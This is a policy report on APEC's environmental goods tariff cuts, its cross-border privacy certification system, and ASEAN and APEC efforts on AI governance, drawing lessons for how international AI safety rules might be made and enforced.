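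Most members eventually kept the promise, though several were late. In January 2016, a few weeks after the deadline, APEC announced that all 21 had published plans to carry it out, but did not say how many had finished (APEC, 2016). The Philippines still needed an executive order to reduce the last six of its tariffs, according to PortCalls. Eighteen members had fully complied by December 2019, and Indonesia became the nineteenth in early 2021 (APEC, 2021).

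*A Review of the APEC List of Environmental Goods* (Kuriyama 2021) reported that Chile and Thailand were still short of the target that October. Chile needed a new law to lower its uniform 6 percent tariff by one percentage point for these products. The cut would have made little practical difference because Chile's trade agreements had already lowered the average tariff on its imports to about 1 percent. Thailand exceeded the limit in three product categories, and its finance ministry was considering a proposal to comply.

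Nineteen of the 21 members complied, but the promise required little of most members. Their average tariff on the 54 products was already 2.9 percent at the end of 2011, and five members met the target for every product before APEC chose the list (APEC, 2012). According to Vijil, only about 12 percent of members' imports of these goods faced tariffs above 5 percent. Members' tariffs on such goods had been falling for years. Vijil also found that the products on APEC's list had lower tariffs than those on other lists under discussion at the WTO, which suggests that governments picked goods with little tariff left to cut.

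The other sixteen members each had at least one tariff to cut. Seven exceeded the 5 percent limit for at least ten of the 54 product categories, including four that exceeded it for more than half. South Korea charged more than 5 percent on about 73 percent of its imports of the listed goods, but never more than 8 percent. China charged as much as 35 percent on some products, but its tariffs exceeded the limit on only about 15 percent of its imports. Russia also had many tariffs to cut, but it joined the WTO in August 2012, which also required it to lower tariffs.

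Indonesia is better evidence that the promise changed policy. Its WTO limits on these goods averaged about 25 percent, so it could have kept its remaining high tariffs. It still cut those tariffs to 5 percent, more than five years after the deadline. It may also have had domestic reasons, but APEC's target at least explains why it chose that rate for those products.

By 2021 the average tariff on the listed environmental goods was 1.6 percent, not yet counting Indonesia's latest cuts (APEC, 2022). The average had fallen by 1.3 percentage points since 2011, and APEC's promise caused at most that much of a reduction, unless tariffs would otherwise have risen.

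### The effect on trade

World trade in the listed products grew by 6.4 percent between 2012 and 2019, compared with 1.9 percent for all goods. Trade in them among APEC members grew by 7 percent. Kuriyama lists lower tariffs as one possible reason, along with stricter environmental rules, government subsidies, better technology and high oil prices.

The comparison is also fragile, because the customs data are too coarse. APEC's promise often applied to only some of the goods in a customs category, but the trade statistics count all of them. One category combines solar heliostats, which are mirrors that follow the sun, with a range of other optical devices. APEC members' exports in that category fell by $38.5 billion. Their exports of all the listed products rose by 5.7 percent, but without this one category the increase would have been about 25 percent:

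2012: 309.9 − 80.1 = $229.8 billion

2019: 327.9 − 41.6 = $286.3 billion

Neither growth rate measures the effect of the tariff cuts. Tran and Kalirajan's *APEC's exports of environmental goods* tried to explain members' export performance between 2007 and 2014. It found no sign that APEC's efforts to reduce tariffs had eased the constraints on those exports, but its data end a year before the deadline for the cuts.

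Vijil's model also implies a small effect. Halving tariffs on the listed goods would raise imports by an estimated 4.7 percent in South Korea, 3.3 percent in China, 0.9 percent in the United States and not at all in Japan, which had almost no tariffs left to cut. APEC's promise mostly required smaller cuts than this, so its effect on trade was probably even smaller.

Using older data, Vijil estimated that product regulations and similar measures restricted members' trade in these goods as much as a tariff of about 26 percent would, while actual tariffs averaged 3.8 percent. Some of these regulations protect health or safety, so removing them all would be undesirable.

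### Why the WTO talks stalled

In January 2014, fourteen WTO members, ten of them also in APEC, agreed to negotiate a binding deal on environmental goods that would start from APEC's list. The talks broke down in December 2016, when the participants could not agree on which products to cover. China, for example, wanted to include bicycles, and the European Union resisted.

An imbalance that Vijil had identified in 2014 lay behind the quarrel over products. The United States, Japan and the European Union already had very low tariffs on APEC's 54 products, so they had little to offer in return for cuts by others. In Vijil's model, halving the participants' tariffs would raise their combined imports by about $5.4 billion, with China accounting for $3.0 billion and South Korea for $1.2 billion.

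A longer list would have given the other participants more to offer, but it would also have included products they wanted to protect. APEC had avoided this problem by choosing goods with low tariffs and capping them at 5 percent, a rate China already met on average. The WTO negotiators wanted to remove tariffs altogether and make the cuts permanent. APEC's success in 2012 was therefore a poor guide to what the same governments would accept in a binding agreement.

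APEC itself has not gone much further. It updated the customs codes on its environmental goods list in 2024, but by March 2025 its officials had not yet finished a framework for choosing new products.

### Precision, deadlines and cost

The environmental goods promise was much more precise than the Bogor Goals. It specified the products, the maximum tariff rate and the deadline, so anyone could compare it with a country's published tariffs. Officials in a country that was behind could tell their finance ministry or parliament exactly what the country still had to do. Chile's Senate was working on a one-percentage-point cut almost six years after the deadline, which suggests that a voluntary promise can stay on a government's agenda even without a penalty for ignoring it. Few commitments on AI would be so easy to check, because governments do not publish anything like a tariff schedule for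 the safety of AI models.

When APEC's leaders set the tariff target in 2011, they also promised to deal with other barriers, including local-content rules, which favor locally made parts, but they attached no comparable list or numerical limit to that promise. In May 2021 Kuriyama counted 223 discriminatory measures, other than tariffs and technical rules, that affected the listed products in the region. Local-content rules accounted for 35 of them, and the largest group was export subsidies and other export-related measures.

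Part of the difference was that governments use subsidies and local-content rules to build up industries they consider important, so they would find these harder to give up than a few points of tariff on goods they mostly imported cheaply already. The plan for fish also had exact targets and dates, but they did not help once Japan decided it would lose too much from the cuts. In APEC's trade record, precise targets changed policy mainly where a government was already close to the target and had no powerful industry to protect.

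## APEC privacy certification: voluntary for states, enforceable against companies

APEC's trade targets were promises by governments, whereas its privacy system, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), relies on promises by companies. Each participating company publicly commits to protect the personal data it sends abroad, and a regulator in its home country can act against it if it breaks that commitment. The system's founding text creates no binding international obligations.

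### How the system works

In November 2004 APEC's ministers endorsed the APEC Privacy Framework, whose nine principles include preventing harm, giving people choices about their data and holding companies accountable. Members' privacy laws differed, and some restricted sending data abroad. In 2007 ministers launched a pathfinder, APEC's form of opt-in group, to turn the principles into rules that a company could follow across the region. IBM became the first company certified under these rules in 2013.

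Under APEC's published rules, an economy that wants to join the CBPR system needs a law that protects personal information and a public authority that can investigate breaches. The authority must belong to a 2010 APEC arrangement through which privacy regulators help one another. The government then explains how it could enforce the CBPR requirements at home and states that it intends to use at least one approved certifier, which APEC calls an Accountability Agent. A panel of officials from three economies reports on whether the applicant meets these conditions. A participant can leave with one month's notice.

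The panel also examines would-be certifiers and makes a recommendation to all 21 APEC members. If nobody objects by a deadline, APEC recognizes the certifier for a year, and it must then reapply. Any member can reject a certifier, even one that does not take part in the system. In 2025 the panel had to request a "consensus determination" before VeraSafe, an American firm, could certify American companies (APEC Joint Oversight Panel, 2025).

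A company that wants a certificate fills in a questionnaire about its privacy practices. The certifier checks the answers and supporting documents against the current 50 requirements and may ask for changes. It can apply a stricter standard than APEC's but not a weaker one. Once certified, the company appears in a public directory that lists its renewal date and the certifier and regulator responsible for it.

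### Where the legal force comes from

Companies apply voluntarily, but once certified they must follow their stated privacy policies or face penalties under domestic law. In the United States, for example, the law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that advertises its certificate but ignores APEC's requirements.

APEC's privacy system places almost no obligation on governments, but its requirements for companies are fairly precise, and certifiers and national regulators apply them. ASEAN's haze treaty is almost the reverse, since it is binding on governments but vague.

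If a Korean customer complains that a certified American company has misused her data, the company gets the first chance to resolve the complaint, followed by its certifier and then the FTC. South Korea's regulator can ask the FTC for help, but the FTC can decline. The customer's protection therefore depends heavily on an agency in another country.

The FTC has used its powers mostly in simple cases. In 2016 it brought its first case involving the CBPR, against Very Incognito Technologies, a maker of handheld vaporizers that claimed to take part in the system but had no certificate. Three software companies settled similar charges in 2017. The settlements barred them from making such claims but did not fine them. These cases help protect the certificate from false claims, but they are weaker evidence that regulators will check how certified companies handle data, which is much harder to establish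 than whether a company is listed in a directory.

Certifiers can also fail to do their job. In 2014 TRUSTe, an American certifier, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies displaying its privacy seals. It still remained the system's largest certifier, responsible for 38 of the 75 companies in the APEC directory described below.

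### Nine economies and 75 companies

Nine of APEC's 21 members joined the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system. The directory in APEC's *CBPR System* lists certified companies in only five of them. The latest certification it lists dates from August 2024.

| Participating economy | Certified companies | Certifiers in the directory |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | TRUSTe, BBB National Programs, NCC Group, Schellman |
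| South Korea | 13 | Korea Internet & Security Agency |
| Singapore | 6 | Infocomm Media Development Authority |
| Japan | 4 | JIPDEC |
| Taiwan | 1 | Institute for Information Industry |
| Australia, Canada, Mexico and the Philippines | 0 | None |

A company normally needs a certifier in its home economy, so a government's decision to join does little for local companies until a certifier is available there. Australia joined in November 2018, according to its Attorney-General's Department, but had no certified companies in the directory almost six years later. The National Law Review reported that Singapore appointed its certifier in July 2019 and was only the third economy to put the system into operation.

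The number of companies understates the system's reach, because one certificate can cover many subsidiaries. The directory included Apple, Cisco, IBM and Salesforce, but not Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, which handle enormous amounts of personal data and are among the companies an AI certification scheme would most need to attract.

### Why few companies apply

Certification takes money and staff time, and companies must renew it every year. In Singapore, the assessment fee depends partly on a company's size, according to IMDA, the government agency that certifies companies. IMDA's *Global and APEC CBPR Information Kit* (2025) explains how companies can apply for government grants toward the cost. The grants suggest that cost discourages smaller companies, but cost cannot explain why the largest technology companies stay away.

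A bigger problem is that the certificate does not replace any country's privacy law. A certified company must still obey the law wherever it operates, and the certifier does not check whether it does. The certificate has direct legal value only where a government accepts it as a basis for sending data abroad. Singapore does, and APEC's *What is the Cross-Border Privacy Rules System* notes that Japanese law and the trade agreement among Canada, Mexico and the United States recognize it. A company does not need a certificate to send data out of a country that does not restrict data exports.

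The European Union's rules matter more to many large companies. Its General Data Protection Regulation applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and the most serious breaches can bring fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The regulation also restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and a CBPR certificate is not enough to meet its requirements. Companies rely on standard contracts, internal rules approved by European regulators, or an "adequacy" decision, a European Commission finding that a country's law protects data well enough.

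The European Commission's 2019 adequacy decision for Japan ruled out APEC's CBPR system as a basis for sending Europeans' data onward from Japan to a third country, partly because the system's protections were clearly weaker than those the decision required. A Japanese company that handles European data therefore needs another legal arrangement for such transfers, and the APEC certificate then adds little. South Korea also takes part in the CBPR while relying on an EU adequacy decision, whose first review the European Data Protection Board discussed in November 2026. ASEAN's 2026 digital agreement contains data-flow rules as well, so companies in Southeast Asia have another system to consider.

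The certificate is also a common standard, so it becomes more useful as more governments and companies adopt it. Sidley's *Singapore Joins APEC Program for Harmonization of Personal Data Protection Standards* (2018) made this point when only a few economies took part. Companies had to adapt to the EU's rules to keep serving European customers, but APEC had to persuade them to join a small network in the hope that it would grow.

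### The move out of APEC

In April 2022 Canada, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States announced a separate Global CBPR Forum. It would base its certification system on APEC's but run it independently, according to the *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Declaration*, published by the Philippines' National Privacy Commission. The U.S. Department of Commerce promised automatic recognition for existing certifiers and certified companies in its *Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Declaration FAQ* (2022). Australia and Mexico joined later, so all nine participants in APEC's system became members of the Forum.

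The move let countries outside APEC join, and APEC members that had never taken part, including China and Russia, could no longer object to certifiers. Their ability to object may have mattered less in practice than in theory, since APEC had recognized a certifier in Taiwan, which it could not have done if China had objected.

The new certificates became available on June 2, 2025. The Global CBPR Forum (2025) said about 100 companies, covering more than 2,000 entities, were certified at launch. That is more than the 75 in APEC's older directory, but the totals may not be comparable because the Forum also certifies companies that only process data for others.

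By November 2025 the Forum had gained one full member from outside APEC, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own data protection law. The Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* also listed Bermuda, Mauritius, Nigeria and the United Kingdom as associates. An associate must support the Forum's principles and have an enforceable privacy law, but does not have to use a certifier or accept the certificates for data transfers. Thailand had said it intended to join in 2025 but was not on the list. The Global CBPR Forum announced no further members on its *News* page between then and June 2026, although Peru co-hosted a workshop in March 2026.

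Leaving APEC did not reduce participation, since the twelve APEC members outside the Forum had not joined the earlier system. It also did little to increase participation. Removing the veto could not give companies a stronger reason to apply or make the EU accept the certificate.

It did make the rules easier to strengthen. In *Updates to the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules System Strengthen Global Interoperability* (March 2026), the Global CBPR Forum announced that it would increase its requirements from 50 to 57. The additions cover children's data, sensitive information, risk assessment and telling people when a breach has exposed their data. Companies that first certify or renew on or after April 1, 2027 must meet them. Until then, the Forum's requirements remain the same as APEC's, which APEC last updated in November 2019.

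Even the smaller group had to consider its least able members. The Global CBPR Forum surveyed members and associates to find out which proposed requirements all of them could enforce, according to its *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2025). The revision will take effect three years after the review began in 2024. EU law already contains several of the new requirements, so the update may help the Forum win wider recognition. In *Global CBPR and PRP Certifications Launched* (2025), Covington expected multiple jurisdictions to accept the certificates for data transfers, but acceptance by the EU would matter most to multinational companies.

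### What a scheme for AI developers could copy

Governments could set up a similar scheme for AI developers without a treaty. They would need written requirements, approved auditors, annual renewal and a public list of certified developers. Even a country with little AI capacity, such as Laos, could consult the list before buying an AI system for a government office.

The rules for certifiers would be especially useful if applied to AI auditors. APEC's *Accountability Agent Application for CBPR* (2019) requires certifiers to be free of conflicts of interest, to show how they guard against such conflicts, and to publish complaint statistics and anonymized accounts of cases. The Global CBPR Forum's *Accountability Agent Application* adds that a certifier must be subject to enforcement and may certify only companies that are also subject to it. An auditor paid by an AI developer would have reason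 to be lenient, and the TRUSTe case suggests that written rules are not enough unless a regulator also checks the auditors.

The privacy system's assessment method would transfer less well to AI. A certifier can learn a good deal about a company's privacy practices from a questionnaire and internal documents, but these wouldn't show whether a new AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Auditors would have to test the model itself, which requires access, computing power and scarce technical skills. They would also need to update their tests much faster than privacy officials have revised their requirements, because a new model can have abilities its predecessor lacked.

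Enforcement would depend mainly on the states where developers are based, which for frontier AI are mostly the United States and China. If an American developer broke its certified promises and harmed users in Indonesia, the Indonesian government could ask the FTC to act but could not require it to. An auditor in Singapore could withdraw the developer's certificate, but Singapore's regulators could impose a penalty only if the developer's conduct fell under Singapore's law. China has not joined either privacy system, so an AI scheme with the same members would leave out the second-largest group of frontier developers. If China did join, foreign users of Chinese models would depend on Chinese regulators for enforcement.

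Developers would also need a reason to apply. Japan and Singapore give companies a reason to get the privacy certificate by accepting it for data transfers, and a government could similarly require an AI certificate for public contracts. A government that buys a lot could make certification worthwhile for a frontier developer, but a smaller buyer would probably need several others to adopt the same requirement.

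## ASEAN on AI: voluntary guides, a safety network and a binding digital agreement

Between February 2024 and October 2025, ASEAN published two guides and a roadmap on AI and declared a regional AI safety network, all of them voluntary. In November 2026 its members signed a binding agreement on the digital economy, which covers AI as one subject among many. ASEAN has no treaty specifically on AI and no certification scheme for AI developers. The voluntary texts have had few clear effects on national law so far, and the binding agreement seems to require little on AI beyond cooperation.

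| Instrument | Addressed to | What it asks for | Money and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, 2024 | Companies and other organizations | Assess risks, decide how far humans should be involved, tell people when AI is in use | Organizations pay their own costs and choose whether to take part |
| Expanded Guide on generative AI, 2025 | Governments | Consider policies in nine areas, including testing and incident reporting | Recommendations only |
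| Responsible AI Roadmap, 2025–2030 | Governments | Put responsible AI into practice | Depends partly on the safety network |
| AI Safety Network, declared in October 2025 | Governments, working with companies, researchers and civil society | Share knowledge, coordinate research, help develop safeguards | Leaders left the funding to ministers |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement, signed in November 2026 | Governments | Cooperate on AI and follow common rules on other digital subjects | Binding, with members moving at different speeds |

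### Advice for companies

ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024) is mainly for organizations that build or use AI. It lists seven principles, such as transparency, fairness and security, and gives advice in four areas: overseeing AI internally, involving humans in decisions, managing the system over its lifetime, and communicating with the people it affects.

The advice on human involvement is the most concrete. An organization first assesses how much harm a wrong decision could do, and an annex provides a template for this. It then chooses one of three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the system acts alone. A hospital might want a doctor to make every diagnosis, while an online shop could let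 the system recommend products without supervision.

The Guide also recommends practices that would help an outside auditor. It advises organizations to keep a record of how they built a system and how it reaches decisions, test it regularly for bias, and consider publishing "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performed in tests. But no auditor has a right to see any of this. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide does not override national law. Companies do not have to tell ASEAN whether they follow it, so ASEAN has no reliable way to find out how many do. The Guide includes six case studies, three of them from Singapore, but organizations that volunteer as examples are probably more careful than most.

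The Guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning mostly systems that classify data or make predictions, and excludes military uses. Its phrase "non-military or dual-use applications" leaves unclear whether it covers systems with both civilian and military uses. This ambiguity affects general-purpose models, since one that finds flaws in software can help both a bank's security staff and an attacker. ASEAN's defense ministers (2025) addressed military AI separately in a joint statement from Penang, Malaysia, that February.

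The Guide cites the framework that Singapore published for its own companies in January 2020 and gives advice in the same four areas. ASEAN thus spread one member's approach to the others. This was quick, and it spared governments with few specialists from starting from nothing. It also meant that Singapore, the member with the most experience of AI governance, had to change little.

### Advice for governments

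The 2024 Guide also named six risks of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content): mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, and bias. It proposed a working group of officials from each member state to continue work on the subject. ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024) provided for the group, and its *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) widened the group's role to include AI safety, laws, regulations and standards.

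ASEAN's *Expanded Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (2025) gives policymakers options for dealing with the six risks. Its nine policy areas are broader than those of the first guide and include security, safety research and ways to show where content came from. The sections on incident reporting and testing matter most for regional cooperation, because a government that finds a problem with a model could warn the others.

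Under the Expanded Guide, developers and the organizations that use their systems should reduce risks to an "acceptable level", but they may work out the details of that level themselves. Part of the reason is technical. The guide describes methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave unsafely, but adds that researchers still need to establish reliable common practices. A government that wanted to require safety tests in early 2025 would have had trouble specifying which tests a model had to pass.

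It also puts off dealing with the risks from the most advanced models because they "are not widespread in ASEAN at this time". This reasoning would suit a local pollutant better than software, since a user in Jakarta can reach a model in California over the internet, and a criminal anywhere can use that model against an Indonesian bank. Without frontier developers in the region, ASEAN governments can do less about how such models are trained, so the delay may reflect their lack of influence as well as a low estimate of the danger.

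The Responsible AI Roadmap covers 2025 to 2030. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn described it as a source of practical tools for member states. He also presented the AI Safety Network as the way to carry out the roadmap, so delays to the network could delay the roadmap too.

### A safety network that has yet to open

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). On October 26, 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the network. According to ASEAN (2025), the members share an interest in realizing AI's potential while reducing its risks.

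CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes the network as voluntary and non-binding. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, support the development of national and regional safeguards, and assist the working group and the senior officials who oversee digital policy. The description mentions no power to inspect a developer, demand access to a model or require a member to report an incident. The network would score low on obligation, precision and delegation, the three scales of legalization.

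Leaders agreed to create the network before deciding how to pay for it. In the declaration, they left the network's operating rules and a "sustainable funding model" to ministers, and asked Malaysia to return with a formal proposal. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council expected a headquarters to open in Malaysia in early 2026, with its own secretariat and a governing council of senior officials from the member states (*ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025).

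The digital ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026 and endorsed the declaration their leaders had already adopted. Malaysia's minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The published statement included no budget or opening date. Six months later, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year".

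By early December 2026, ASEAN had not publicized an opening, budget or staff size for the network, or any model tests or incidents that members had shared through it. Officials may have done preparatory work privately. Thirteen months is also not long by the region's standards. The monitoring office AMRO took about two years to open, and ASEAN's haze center still had no legal basis after 24 years. But AMRO's members had billions of dollars at stake, and no comparable sum depends on the safety network.

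ASEAN's other AI plans mostly aim to get more people to use it. In July 2026 it was preparing a leaders' declaration on AI for small businesses. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that Singapore intends to build on this work as chair in 2027, with shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders. Wider use of AI is compatible with greater safety, but both require the limited time of the same few officials, especially in the poorer member states.

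Outside partners could provide some of what the network lacks. On November 17, 2026, Japan's prime minister announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026). A day earlier, The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026) reported that Malaysia wanted to work with China on AI rules and safeguards. Foreign money and training have also helped ASEAN's work on haze. But a network that relied on Chinese experts to test Chinese models, or on American experts to test American ones, would struggle to convince others that its results were independent.

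### What members have done on their own

The order of events makes it hard to show that the ASEAN guides influenced national policy. If they did, rules written after February 2024, when the first guide came out, should resemble the guides more than earlier rules did. But Singapore's framework came four years before the first guide, and Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics two months before it. Malaysia published national guidelines in September 2024, but their seven principles match those in its national AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025. When a newer national text resembles ASEAN's 2024 Guide, both may have drawn on Singapore's framework, or on the UNESCO and EU texts that the Guide's drafters consulted.

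The guides could be most useful to governments such as those of Cambodia and Laos, which had no AI strategy in September 2025 and could adapt a ready-made text. However, a government can copy a list of principles without hiring anyone to apply them.

Vietnam went much further than ASEAN's voluntary guides. Its National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect on March 1, 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and places legal duties on the companies that supply or use them, with the strictest duties for high-risk systems. This makes it closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything ASEAN has published. ASEAN's voluntary approach did not prevent Vietnam from writing binding rules, which counts against the worry that soft agreements delay stronger ones. But it also gave Vietnam's neighbors no particular reason to do the same.

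Indonesia also acted alone, by blocking a chatbot. In January 2026 people were using Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes and which is built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. On January 10 Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week. All three had restored access by early February, after the company promised changes.

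Indonesia could do this without an ASEAN rule or another member's consent. The region's digital ministers happened to meet in Hanoi from January 12 to 16, while the blocks were spreading. Bernama's report of the Malaysian minister's statement on the meeting covers the safety network, a new digital masterplan, data centers and the digital economy agreement, but does not mention Grok.

The blocks suggest that governments with little AI capacity can still pressure a foreign developer by closing their markets to it. The three countries together have more than 400 million people. But regulators in Britain and California were investigating the company at the same time, so Southeast Asian governments can take only part of the credit for its changes. A block is also a crude tool, suited to a visible harm from a consumer product that runs on the developer's own computers. It would do little about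 a model that anyone can download, or a criminal who uses a model from another country.

### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's guides are voluntary, so the region's main experiment with legally binding rules that touch on AI is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that talks began in September 2023 and that members signed the agreement in Manila on November 14, 2026. It will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

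DEFA is due to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be May 13, 2027, but members must first complete their own approval procedures. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The 2019 agreement took almost three years to come into force.

The agreement covers digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, digital identity, cybersecurity, competition and the movement of skilled workers, as well as AI. Some of its obligations are precise. For example, Wired-Gov notes that it bans import duties on digital transmissions such as downloaded software. Anyone could tell whether a government had broken that rule by checking whether it imposed such a duty.

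Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the first projects could include payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents, but he did not list AI. Like the region's payment links, these projects set common standards, so members have little reason to cheat.

### What it requires on AI

More detailed accounts of DEFA suggest that its provisions on AI are weaker than the common rules described in news reports. When the talks ended, ASEAN (2026) listed AI under "emerging technologies". Kao spoke of "cooperation in emerging technologies, with particular focus on AI", which would prepare for later regulation. In *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the signing, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada also places AI in the part of the agreement on cooperation and expects it to complement ASEAN's voluntary guides.

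According to these accounts, governments have a legal duty to work together on AI, but not to make developers test their models, report incidents or meet a safety standard. A member could probably comply by sending officials to meetings and sharing information about its policies.

The order in which negotiators finished the chapters supports this reading. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, they had largely settled the provisions on AI and emerging technologies by October 2025. Data flows, personal data protection, digital identity and payments took longer because members' laws differed and governments wanted to keep control over these areas. The foundation notes that the chapters finished early were generally those that touched least on national regulation. The earlier guides may also have helped by giving negotiators shared language on AI. But the AI provisions would surely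 have taken longer too if they had required Vietnam to weaken its planned law or Laos to set up an AI regulator.

A formal dispute over AI is unlikely. ASEAN has had a procedure for economic disputes since 1996, but members have never taken a case through it. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expected the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) to rely more on coordination, training and gradual implementation than on formal disputes. Even if the procedure covers AI, a complaining state would have to show that another had failed to cooperate, which would be very hard unless the agreement specified what cooperation involved. It is similarly hard to show that a state has breached its duty to prevent fires under ASEAN's haze treaty.

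Members that are ready can start a specific project before the others and leave it open for them to join, as in an ASEAN minus X arrangement. Gan gave the example of a few countries allowing data to flow freely in particular sectors, with safeguards for privacy and national security. Gan said this would let ASEAN advance "not at the slowest member" but at each country's own pace. The ASEAN Charter requires consent before some members can go ahead without the rest, and members seem to have given it in advance by signing DEFA.

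The same flexibility could apply to AI. Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam, for instance, might agree to accept one another's safety assessments, so that developers would not have to repeat the same test in each country. Companies would welcome this, and the agreement could begin with two members. It would cover only a small share of global AI development, but potentially a much larger share of the AI systems used in those three countries, which their governments can regulate most easily.

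### How much has hardened

DEFA shows that ASEAN members will accept more binding rules on digital subjects, but in some areas it extends binding rules they already had. The 2019 agreement it replaces was already a treaty, and Digital Watch's *ASEAN agreement on e-commerce is signed in Singapore* lists its commitments on cybersecurity, data flows and the protection of consumers and personal data.

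Import duties are a better example of hardening. For years, members of the World Trade Organization kept renewing a temporary promise not to charge duties on electronic transmissions, but they let it expire in March 2026. DEFA turns that promise into a lasting obligation within ASEAN. Governments had not been charging these duties anyway, so, as with APEC's environmental goods, most members found the firm, precise rule easy to keep.

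ASEAN's approach to AI has changed more in legal form than in content. Members went from voluntary guides to a binding agreement in under three years, compared with the seven they took to replace their first haze plan with a treaty. But the agreement's AI provisions appear about as vague as the guides, and no outside body will interpret or enforce them. Abbott and colleagues would call this a rise in obligation with little change in precision or delegation.

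The agreement does make further steps easier. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, members can develop it through later protocols, which could add specific duties. The ozone treaties became stricter in this way, helped by measurable limits and funding for poorer countries. An AI protocol would need equivalents, but ASEAN has so far neither agreed on how to measure dangerous capabilities nor created a fund for members that lack the staff to look for them.

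### Should ASEAN make its AI rules binding?

Supporters of firmer rules point first to the problems caused by differing national policies. ERIA, a research institute that serves ASEAN and East Asian governments, counted only six members with explicit AI strategies and warned that fragmented policies were holding back innovation and leaving gaps in ethical safeguards. Its *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future* argued for including AI commitments in DEFA. A company that sells an AI system in eleven countries would rather meet one standard, even a fairly strict one, than eleven.

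Bargaining power is another argument for binding rules. Suppose a safety measure would cost a foreign developer $50 million, and the developer earns a profit of $20 million in each of four ASEAN countries. If one country demands the measure, the developer does better to leave that market. If all four demand it together, leaving would cost $80 million, so the developer does better to comply and keep the remaining $30 million. A voluntary guide cannot produce this result, because the developer can expect some of the four to drop the demand. A binding rule makes the threat of exclusion more believable, but only if all four would carry it out.

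The opposing argument is that consensus lets the least prepared members block a strict rule. If Vietnam's neighbors accepted only a weak standard and made it uniform across the region, Vietnam might face pressure to loosen its own law. To avoid this, a regional rule would have to set a minimum and let members adopt stricter rules.

Speed is another problem. ASEAN took almost three years to negotiate DEFA, while developers release new frontier models every few months. A treaty that named particular tests could be out of date before it entered into force. One written in general terms to avoid this could be as hard to apply as the haze treaty. Governments can also regulate AI without ASEAN, as Vietnam did by passing a law and Indonesia did by blocking a service.

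These objections are strong against a comprehensive ASEAN law on AI, but weaker against a narrow duty that would need little revision as the technology changes. Members could, for example, promise to warn one another within a few days when an AI system causes serious harm. The promise would not need to name any model or test, yet it would be precise enough to check. It would take few resources and help every member prepare, much as shared satellite data on fires does. Companies might resist, and a government might be reluctant to admit that one of its banks or hospitals had failed, so members would probably have to agree to keep some reports confidential.

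The Expanded Guide already includes incident reporting among its nine policy areas, and the safety network could collect the reports. But members without trained staff would notice few incidents and so report few, even if reporting were binding. An incident rule would therefore have to come with money for the network and for its least prepared members.

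## APEC on AI: what the United States and China could both accept

APEC's texts on AI need the approval of both the United States and China, since any member can block one, whereas ASEAN's need no approval from a state that builds frontier models. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the two rivals agreed to several APEC documents on AI. These promote the use of AI and training for workers, but they set no limits on frontier development, do not call for tests before a model's release, and give nobody the power to supervise developers.

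### From Gyeongju to Shenzhen

APEC's leaders adopted an AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, which ended on November 1, 2025. Its three goals are to help economies adopt AI, to build skills, and to attract investment in data centers and the energy they need (APEC, 2025). Its twelve actions include encouraging each government to review its own readiness for AI, if it wishes, and promoting the "voluntary exchange" of knowledge about policies.

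China hosted APEC in 2026. Digital ministers met in Chengdu on July 23 and adopted a statement covering digital technology and AI. A forum the next day produced a shorter text on AI alone, APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). Unlike the Initiative, it addressed cross-border data flows and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) reports that participants said the next challenge was turning AI into practical benefits rather than building more powerful models.

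The leaders met in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, 2026. Their main document, the Shenzhen Outlook, covers topics from energy to fishing. Its innovation section encourages members to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of technology (APEC, 2026). The leaders also adopted a separate statement on digital technologies and employment that supports retraining, digital tools for small businesses and the use of technology to match workers with jobs (APEC, 2026).

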